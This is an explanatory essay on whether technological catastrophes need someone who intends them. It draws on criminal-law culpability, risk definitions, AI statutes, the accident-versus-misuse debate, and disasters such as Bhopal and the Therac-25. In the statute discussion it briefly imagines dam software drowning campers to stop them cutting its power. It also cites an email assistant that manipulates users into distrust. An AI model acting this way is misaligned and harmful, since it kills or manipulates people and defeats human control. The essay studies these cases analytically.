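# Does a technological catastrophe need someone who intends it?

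## What do malice, premeditation, intent and recklessness mean?

Malice, premeditation, intent and recklessness describe a person's state of mind when they do harm. Criminal lawyers use them to grade offences. The same ideas appear, often unnamed, in arguments about dangerous technology, where people tend to answer a warning of catastrophe by asking who would want one.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up this reply again in the autumn of 2026. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, answered that any AI strong enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and so would not set out to exterminate people. If one did, he added, people could fight back with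 tools that include comparably powerful AIs. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to hurt and kill each other. Both his reassurance and his worry depend on what an AI or a person wants, although he mentions in passing that the destruction might be accidental.

In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) raises the objection that AI would have no motive to destroy humanity, and partly answers it. Cashmore argues that people imagine a machine uprising because they attribute human emotions to machines. But a living thing can survive without consciously wanting to, and an unfeeling program that rewrote itself to compete for resources might come to protect itself in much the same way.

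An argument by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert may help explain why the objection "who would want that?" comes so easily. In a Los Angeles Times column, *If Only Gay Sex Caused Global Warming* (2006), he asked why the US government spent billions of dollars on preventing terrorism and almost nothing on preventing a rise in sea level that could flood lower Manhattan, which he thought was more likely. Part of his explanation, as summarised by State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University blog, is that human brains are very good at thinking about other people's devious schemes, and nobody is plotting to warm the climate. This is an evolutionary explanation, not a measured result. If it is right, people will naturally ask who would want a threat to happen, even though that question is a poor way to identify serious threats.

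### Three questions inside the objection

The objection conflates three questions. The first is whether the word "risk" implies that somebody means harm, or refers only to how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The second is whether large disasters in fact require someone who intends them. The third is whether anybody can be morally or legally at fault for a disaster that nobody wanted.

Whether a disaster happens, whether anyone is to blame, whether there is a risk and whether anyone intends harm are separate questions. An earthquake may break a sound dam and drown a village without anyone being to blame. A saboteur may plant a bomb on the dam and be to blame even if it fails to go off. An engineer who finds a crack in the dam can report a risk without any view on whether someone wants a flood.

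People find it hard to judge the amount of harm separately from the intent behind it. In the experiment reported in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, lay people, attorneys and judges rated how harmful various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The accidental and intentional acts covered an equivalent range of harms, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful. Legal training did not close the gap, since attorneys and judges rated accidental harms lower than lay people did and intentional harms about the same. People may underestimate accidental harm or overestimate intentional harm, but the ratings alone cannot show which.

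### The ladder of mental states

The most useful definitions come from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, published in 1962 as a template for US states. The Code is not law, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five states whose provisions on guilty states of mind show its influence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. From most to least culpable, these are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

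Suppose a dam operator opens a gate, and the surge of water drowns a man camping on the gravel downstream. The versions of this case that follow differ only in what the operator has in mind.

Purpose is the highest level of culpability in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The operator acts purposely if she opens the gate in order to drown the camper, because his death is then her "conscious object". It doesn't matter whether she hates him or feels nothing about him and wants to inherit his house. She also acts with purpose if she has resolved to drown him unless he pays her. The code treats "intentionally" as another word for "purposely", so intent in this strict sense means aiming at the harm, either for its own sake or as a chosen means to something else.

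The next mental state is knowledge. The operator wants to lower a high reservoir. She sees on her screen that the camper is asleep on the gravel, understands that the surge will kill him, and opens the gate. She is not aiming at his death, and the test is whether her plan would still succeed if he escaped. It would, whereas the plan of the operator who wants the inheritance would fail. The code requires her to be aware that a result such as a death is "practically certain", but it requires less for an existing fact. If she thinks it highly probable that someone is on the gravel and deliberately avoids looking at the screen, she legally knows that someone is there, unless she actually believes the gravel is empty.

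In a case of recklessness, the operator has no screen. She knows that people often camp on the gravel in August and that the warning siren is broken. She thinks the place is probably empty tonight and she wants to go home, so she opens the gate. In the code's phrase, she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Taking the same risk might have been justified if the dam had been about to burst above a town.

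In the negligent version, the operator never thinks about campers. She should have, because a notice about the camping season hangs beside the gate control and a reasonable operator would have read it. The danger to the camper is as great as before, but the operator is unaware of it. For both recklessness and negligence, the code requires a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. A smaller lapse may make someone liable in a civil lawsuit without being a crime.

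Strict liability lies below the ladder because it does not depend on the operator's state of mind. Suppose that this time she reads the notice, checks the screen, sounds a working siren and waits half an hour before opening the gate, but the camper has pitched his tent out of sight and sleeps through it all. If a statute makes whoever opens the gate liable for any death downstream, she is still liable for his. The code's drafters called this "absolute liability" and confined it mainly to minor offences known as violations and to other statutes whose makers plainly meant to impose it. New Hampshire General Court's *Criminal Code* likewise requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but none for a violation.

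Most people would call the reckless, negligent and blameless versions accidents. That is fair if "accident" means only that nobody wanted the harm, but someone may still have been at fault.

Two rules in the code bear on the objection. First, when the legislature has not specified a state of mind for a crime, recklessness is enough, so intent is not the default requirement. Second, the code attaches a mental state separately to each element of an offence: the act, the circumstances and the result. In every version above, the operator opens the gate on purpose, but she drowns the camper on purpose in only one. "She did it deliberately" is therefore true of the act throughout but mostly false of the death, and the two are easy to confuse when the subject is technology. A company may build a chemical plant deliberately without wanting a leak. Pointing out that nobody would want the leak rules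 out purpose, but knowledge, recklessness and negligence are all still possible.

### Where premeditation and malice fit

Premeditation describes when the intent arose and how much thought went into it, and is not a separate level of culpability. An operator who recognises an old enemy on the screen and reaches for the lever acts with purpose, as does one who picks the night a month ahead, but only the second has premeditated the killing. In states that divide murder into degrees, planning can raise a killing from second degree to first. Open Casebook gives the example of a woman who plans her husband's death in cold blood. The Model Penal Code has no degrees of murder. The textbook chapter *§ 31.02 Criminal Homicide* explains that a killing on the spur of the moment can be murder unless a statute specifically requires premeditation.

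Malice, in ordinary speech, is the wish to hurt. It is a motive, and neither malice nor intent requires the other. The operator who drowns a man to get his house acts with purpose but without malice. Another operator may hate all campers and still open the gate one evening without thinking of them. She has malice, but she is only negligent about this death.

Lawyers use the word quite differently. The traditional definition of murder is killing with "malice aforethought", a phrase that misleads on both counts. "Aforethought" has never added anything to the definition of murder in American law, according to *§ 31.02 Criminal Homicide*, and "malice" covers any one of four states of mind:

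- the intention to kill;
- the intention to do grievous bodily injury;
- a "depraved heart", meaning extreme recklessness about human life;
- the intention to commit a felony, where someone dies in the course of it.

Only the first of these requires the killer to aim at a death. As an example of the depraved heart, suppose the dam operator sees bathers all over the riverbed and opens the gate for the fun of watching them run. She hopes they will all get out, but one drowns. The companion chapter *§ 31.05 Murder* states that the accused in such a case does not intend to kill; the law implies malice from how wanton the conduct was. Open Casebook places this state of mind above ordinary recklessness and below knowledge. The felony rule can reach even further. A burglar who breaks into the control room and knocks the lever in the dark may face a murder charge over the death of a camper he never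 thought of.

A person can commit murder without wishing anyone dead, both under the older standard of "malice aforethought" and under the Model Penal Code, which dropped that phrase but kept much of its substance. *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide* explains that under the Code, a killing is murder if the killer acts purposely or knowingly, or recklessly in circumstances that show extreme indifference to the value of human life. Saylor Academy's *Criminal Homicide* notes that many states and the federal government still use the older phrase.

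Intent still matters a lot under these rules. A killing caused by ordinary recklessness is typically manslaughter, a lesser crime than murder, and the code has a separate offence of negligent homicide. The line between reckless murder and reckless manslaughter is also unclear. Open Textbooks' *Depraved Heart Murder* (2015) describes it as a matter for the judge or jury, who often have to decide how reckless the defendant was.

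### AI terms, and how large a catastrophe is

An AI model is a program, trained on large amounts of data, that turns an input such as a written request into an output such as text or computer code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it pursue a task over many steps, for instance by running programs or sending messages. A developer trains the model, a deployer puts it into use in a product or service, and a user gives it tasks, though one company may do all three. At the dam, the developer would be the firm that trained the gate-control software, the deployer would be the water utility that installed it, and the user would be the operator at the desk. In the *Model Penal Code*, a "person" can include a corporation, so the ladder can apply to the firm and the utility as well as to the operator. The code's definition of a person does not mention software.

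Journalists and officials who classify the dangers of AI usually include harm that nobody intends. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 nations and international organisations support, divides the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*. Misuse covers the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or commit crimes.

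"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold, because lawmakers set it far lower than most readers would guess. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of a state law on the most computationally demanding models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human done it. Help with a weapon suggests that someone wants one, but the other two conditions require no such person, and the legislature's findings mention "both malicious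 uses and malfunctions". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's RAISE Act has the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Scholars of global disasters use much higher thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the casualty figure in the California statute, so an accident that qualifies as catastrophic under that statute is very weak evidence about whether an accident could end civilisation.

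An existential catastrophe is larger still. US federal law defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). Some writers also count an irreversible decline of civilisation, as Torres (2017) does in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. The federal statute, which Congress passed in 2022, lists examples of global and existential threats, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and "intentional or accidental threats" from the use and development of emerging technologies.

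## Does the definition of risk include intent?

The standard definitions of risk combine the chance of a harm with its severity, whatever the cause, and do not mention intent. Intent matters later, when analysts estimate how likely an attack is or classify dangers.

### Three definitions compared

The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, gives the broadest definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The notes to the definition, which appear in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, describe an effect as a deviation, good or bad, from what people expected. People usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. The objectives in the definition are those of whoever stands to gain or lose, so a storm, which has no objectives, can still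 put at risk a water utility's objective of preventing drownings.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk more narrowly, counting only harm. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, risk is the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" with "the severity of that harm". The definition does not mention who or what causes the harm. The Act also defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

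Under the Act, even "misuse" does not require malice. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A hospital clerk who uses an appointment-booking tool to decide which patients are urgent could be misusing it in this sense while trying to help them. In arguments about AI catastrophe, by contrast, "misuse" usually means that somebody wants the harm.

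The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* for people who protect federal computer systems, including from deliberate attacks. Even so, its definition of risk has the same two parts. Risk measures "the extent to which an entity is threatened" by a possible event, and it typically depends on how much damage the event would do and how likely it is. The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, so a threat doesn't have to involve an enemy.

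The guide sorts the sources of threats into four types:

- adversarial: hostile attacks, physical or by computer;
- accidental: people's mistakes, including things they forget to do;
- structural: failures of equipment, software or environmental controls such as cooling;
- environmental: natural and man-made disasters, and failures outside the organisation's control.

Only the adversarial type requires someone who means harm. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline. The organisation loses the server whether an outside attacker overwhelmed it, a malicious administrator shut it down, a well-meaning administrator made a mistake, or the hardware or power failed.

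Analysts estimate likelihood differently depending on the type of threat. For an adversarial threat, NIST recommends looking at the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. For other types, analysts use historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. Intent is therefore evidence about how likely an adversarial event is.

Safety engineers also use the term "hazard" for a source of possible harm, such as the water behind a dam. To assess the risk, an engineer estimates how likely the water is to escape and what it would do to the people downstream. A saboteur would change that likelihood, but the water is a hazard even without one.

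### The security formula

Analysts who work on terrorism often use a formula in which intent does have a fixed place:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" is narrower than in NIST's guide and means the probability that somebody attacks. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a port has a 10% chance of being attacked this year, that an attack would succeed half the time, and that a successful one would kill 1,000 people. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50 expected deaths. If nobody wants to attack the port, the threat is zero, and so is the calculated risk. "Who would want that?" is a good question to ask about this formula, but the answer covers only attacks, not accidental fires or collisions in the harbour.

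Security analysts need a notion of intent because attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to defences. An attacker may wait, pick a less protected target, use more resources or change the method. NIST calls this "threat shifting".

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He argued that its three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that it ignores correlations between them, that the resulting risks do not add up properly across targets, and that a defender cannot use the scores to decide how best to spend a budget.

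Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can understate risk when the two are correlated. Suppose a plant leaves its gate unguarded on half of all days. On guarded days nobody attacks, and an attack would fail anyway. On unguarded days the chance of an attack is 2%, and it would certainly succeed. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets a threat of 1% and a vulnerability of 50%, which multiply to a 0.5% daily chance of a successful attack. The true figure is 1%, because the attacker comes only when the gate is unguarded.

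A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, since the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, since they will probably fail. He chooses the one in the middle, so the attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero.

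Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend protecting heavily against it.

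But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will, and then he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which still has only a 30% chance. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- heavy defence against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000;
- light defence against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The conventional advice leads to 36,000 expected deaths, even though the defender's initial probabilities were all correct. Cox proposes modelling the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. When the defender cannot tell what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the least bad worst case.

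The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), however, accepted a looser version, in which risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It found this "philosophically suitable" as a framework for breaking risk into parts. One can accept that framework and still reject multiplying the three together. Cox wants more attention to what attackers know and choose, but he and Brown consider the traditional methods appropriate for earthquakes and tornadoes.

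### What happens to the total if intent is required

Either somebody intends a given catastrophe or nobody does. If each catastrophe counts only once, the total probability is a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(intended catastrophe) + P(unintended catastrophe)

Anyone who requires intent before calling something a risk has deleted the second term.

In a hypothetical example, a dam stands above a village of 5,000 people, all of whom would die if it failed. Over the next ten years, there is a 0.2% chance that a saboteur destroys the dam in order to drown the village, and a 0.8% chance that it fails through flood, faulty gates or an operator's mistake. The total chance of failure is 1%, which gives 50 expected deaths, 10 from sabotage and 40 from the other causes.

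Suppose a sceptic proves that nobody wants to drown the village. That removes 10 expected deaths from the estimate and leaves 40. A sceptic who then concludes that there is no risk has treated the 40 as zero without giving any evidence about floods, gates or operators.

With the two probabilities swapped, the same proof would remove 40 expected deaths and leave 10. So the value of the sceptic's question depends on how common intended catastrophes are compared with unintended ones, and studying motives alone cannot settle that. The unintended term may be tiny for some technology, but someone has to show that it is.

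Some catastrophes are hard to classify by intent. A farmer who breaks the dam to water his fields, and drowns the village, releases the water deliberately but does not intend the deaths. On a strict definition of intent, the catastrophe belongs in the unintended term, even though guards might have stopped him. Classifying catastrophes by intent therefore does not always separate them by which precautions would help.

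### "Catastrophic risk" in American law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition that requires a "foreseeable and material" risk. A risk is foreseeable if someone could have expected it, whether or not anyone wanted the harm. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York dropped earlier wording that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

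The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, follows the same pattern. It keeps the state laws' thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, but widens the part about weapons. It adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and covers any help that is "not publicly available", where the state laws refer to expert-level help. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both, which are also the two factors in the European definition.

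All three texts cover loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending it. The federal bill requires developers to have a plan for handling "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a model. According to Gluck's summary, the state laws count loss of control as such an incident only if actual harm follows.

The definition also covers conduct, without meaningful human oversight, that "would constitute murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. This part is harder to interpret because these crimes generally depend on a state of mind. Suppose that gate-control software opens a dam at night and drowns 60 campers. A human operator who did the same might or might not be guilty of murder, depending on whether she acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or with every reasonable care. The outward conduct is the same in each case, so the comparison with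 a human gives no answer until someone specifies the imagined operator's state of mind.

One solution is to ignore the mental element and look only at what the software did, but that reduces murder to causing a death. The drafters could have written "causing a death" if they had meant that.

On a more natural reading, the imaginary human has the equivalent of the software's information and goals. If the software had camera images of the tents and opened the gates because the campers were about to cut its power, the human looks like a murderer. If it misread a water gauge, the human made a mistake. This reading keeps the usual meaning of "murder", but applying it requires evidence about what was going on inside the model.

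Courts might instead infer a program's state of mind from its behaviour, as juries do with human defendants. But juries can rely on knowing roughly how people think, and they have much less reason to trust that knowledge when judging a program.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not settle whether the imaginary human needs a murderer's state of mind. If the human does, the misread gauge may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Manslaughter and negligent homicide are not on the list. The software did not carry out a cyberattack or help with a weapon, and it is doubtful whether a program that opens a gate by mistake has "evaded" anyone's control. Assault might cover some such cases, since some states count recklessly injuring a person as assault. Otherwise, a definition that seems to be about results would exclude 60 deaths because they involved nothing resembling intent or extreme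 recklessness.

The definition determines which risks a developer must assess and publish plans for, and it does not send anyone to prison. A cautious developer could plan for every kind of lethal behaviour without first deciding which kinds resemble murder.

### Sorting AI risks by intent

Intent can be useful for sorting risks even if it isn't part of the definition of risk. For some years, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives, as when someone turns a drone into a bomb. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

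Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that this scheme puts too much weight on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the incentives people face and how those incentives affect the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent and still contested interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring about a war that many of them entered defensively. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. ("Structural" has nothing to do here with NIST's structural threats, which are equipment failures.)

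Structure does not work well as a third category, however, because it overlaps with the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written in collaboration with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, one can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular danger, but it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural.

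According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to have prevented the collision, but engineers had switched that system off. They did so because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* classes the crash as partly an accident and partly a result of incentives. In a comment under the essay, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word "accident" because he found it hard to believe that the engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe.

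Krueger (2023) developed the objection in a post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He argues that both words are misleading. "Accident" suggests something unpredictable, and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, when almost nobody wants that. He expects fairly selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He compares the danger to climate change and considers most of it structural.

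Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that calling a product's failure an "accident" does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when developers have incentives to be less careful.

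Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, has a practical reason for keeping the distinction. When he talks about an artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) killing everyone, he means a case in which the people who switched it on did not want that. He finds that newcomers keep assuming they did, even after he has corrected them 25 times, and he wants a word that will prevent this misunderstanding. He also denies that accidents are by definition blameless or unforeseeable. For example, the commission President Carter appointed on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame in its report.

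Much of this disagreement is about the associations of the word "accident", as Byrnes suspected, and ordinary usage supports him and Shah, since people do say "an accident waiting to happen". But Krueger has identified a real gap in the division between accident and misuse. He points out in a reply that a known side effect is not an accident. A developer who is practically certain that a product will kill people, and sells it for the money, does not aim at their deaths. Calling this misuse is wrong if misuse requires wanting the harm, and calling it an accident is technically defensible but badly misleading. Criminal lawyers call this mental state knowledge, and it has no obvious place in a choice between accident and misuse. Byrnes came to agree that the dichotomy is a bad one for existential risk, but for a different reason, which is that two countries might each use AI to win a war, as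 their generals wished, and wipe out humanity in the crossfire.

More precise terms for a person's state of mind also cause problems. When another commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher would notice no reckless feelings and conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He preferred to keep the focus on the properties of the AI.

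A finer scheme can avoid some of these difficulties by dividing up the cases in which nobody wants the harm. Critch and Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, borrow the method of safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure ends up on some branch. Their questions are whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Four of the six resulting types do not need anyone who wants the harm:

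- No single institution is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.
- The effect is bigger than the creators expected. In one of the paper's invented stories, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
- The effect is worse than they expected. An email assistant learns that users respond well to advice that makes them nervous, and gradually teaches them to distrust each other.
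- The creators do not care. A company's automated tests show it how to profit by causing trouble between its users, and it never finds a convenient time to stop.

Deliberate harm appears only after these, beginning with criminals who use AI as a weapon. Companies indifferent to harm have their own branch, which addresses much of Krueger's complaint. Critch and Russell also point out that when many systems with different goals interact, there may be no such thing as the creators' intent. They do not claim that a scheme is useful just because it covers every case, since sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

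*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest attempt to count AI risks by intent. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. In the March 2026 version, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the rest have no clear intent in the original sources. AI systems cause 42% of the risks and humans cause 38%.

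In these figures, Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. A harm that somebody knowingly causes without aiming at it would count as intentional, so the share of risks in which somebody aims at the harm may be below 35%. The team did not have a second person independently repeat the coding, and has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

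The counts also don't measure danger. The database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so student plagiarism can count as much as a pandemic, and a risk that appears in ten frameworks can have ten entries. The equal shares show that people who write lists of AI risks include intended and unintended harms about equally often.

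## Have technological disasters happened without anyone meaning harm?

Industrial history has several clear cases of technology doing great harm when nobody wanted it to. The people involved were trying to save money, treat cancer, keep food cold or stop hackers. People have also often used technology to kill on purpose, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the objection that technology does great harm only when somebody wants it to.

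### Bhopal and the Therac-25

Union Carbide India Limited, the subsidiary of an American chemical company, made pesticides in the city of Bhopal. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. By the night of 2 December 1984, about a tonne of water had got into a tank holding some 40 tonnes of the chemical. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure at 11 p.m. About two hours later a safety valve gave way, and the gas spread over the city. It killed an estimated 3,800 people immediately. As many as 10,000 may have died in the first few days, and an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 more over the next two decades.

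The factory had been losing money, and its managers were trying to reduce the losses. In *Impressions of Bhopal*, the chemical engineer Macleod (2014) describes deep cuts to staffing, maintenance and training in 1983. In June 1984 the managers shut down the refrigeration that kept the liquid cool and shipped the coolant to other plants. The scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was off, and the flare meant to burn it was missing a length of pipe that workers had removed for maintenance. The tank was over 80% full, although its designers had meant it to stay below half. Macleod concludes that if these systems had been working, the disaster would have been avoidable or much less severe, however the water got in. Broughton writes that the local government also knew about safety problems but was afraid of losing a large employer.

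An operator testified before the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate, Bhopal, that on the night of the gas leak he had reported trouble to a colleague, who replied that it was tea time and that he would look into it afterwards. In *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), the court convicted seven men and Union Carbide India of causing death by negligence. Drawing on an earlier Supreme Court ruling, the magistrate noted that the moral fault in recklessness "is not located in a desire to cause harm".

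The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine for cancer patients, harmed far fewer people, but much more is known about what each person involved believed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 from lawsuits and government files. The machine could treat patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter between that beam and the patient. On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical locks prevented the beam from coming on in the wrong configuration. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied mostly on software to do this. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because it assumed that testing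 had dealt with them.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and tapped quickly through the remaining fields. The machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software registered only part of the correction. The turntable went to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

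The screen then showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and reported a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He died five months after the accident. Simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

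The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one of them reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks. The operator and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then repeated her keystrokes until they found that the fault appeared only when someone typed fast.

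Nobody involved wanted to burn a patient, but that does not clear the manufacturer. Its staff told the Tyler hospital that they knew of no other overexposures, although a clinic in Ontario had reported an apparent radiation injury the summer before. The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses when a new class of students made unusual typing mistakes, because that machine still had the old protective circuits.

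### Anthrax, refrigerants and a security update

Harm can be unintended even when the technology is military. In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, interviewed families, read gravestones and worked out where the victims had spent their days. Of the 66 patients they could map, 60 had lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long that started at a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cows had died along the same line up to 50 km away. The strip matched the wind direction on Monday 2 April. The team counted 66 deaths and estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

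They did not find out what had caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate looks too high, because 1 to 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the spores fell ill. Even if all 1.2 million residents had received the same dose, that rate would mean 12,000 to 24,000 cases. This would still have been a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, and it was avoided because the wind happened not to blow towards the city.

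Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damaged the ozone layer while working as their makers intended. Home refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, found a CFC that could replace them and was neither toxic nor flammable. He demonstrated this to fellow chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. But because CFCs are so unreactive, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

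Midgley had no reason to suspect that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. After 1974 the manufacturers had a published warning, and DuPont, the largest of them, disputed the science for years while it kept selling CFCs. That is closer to recklessness than to innocent error, but nobody meant to cause the damage.

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed many of its customers' Windows computers with a small file meant to help them recognise a new attack technique. According to the company's analysis, a new rule in the file needed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted anything in the last field. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines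 had already failed. Many could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Few cyberattacks have disrupted so much at once, though this was not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death.

### Are such accidents normal?

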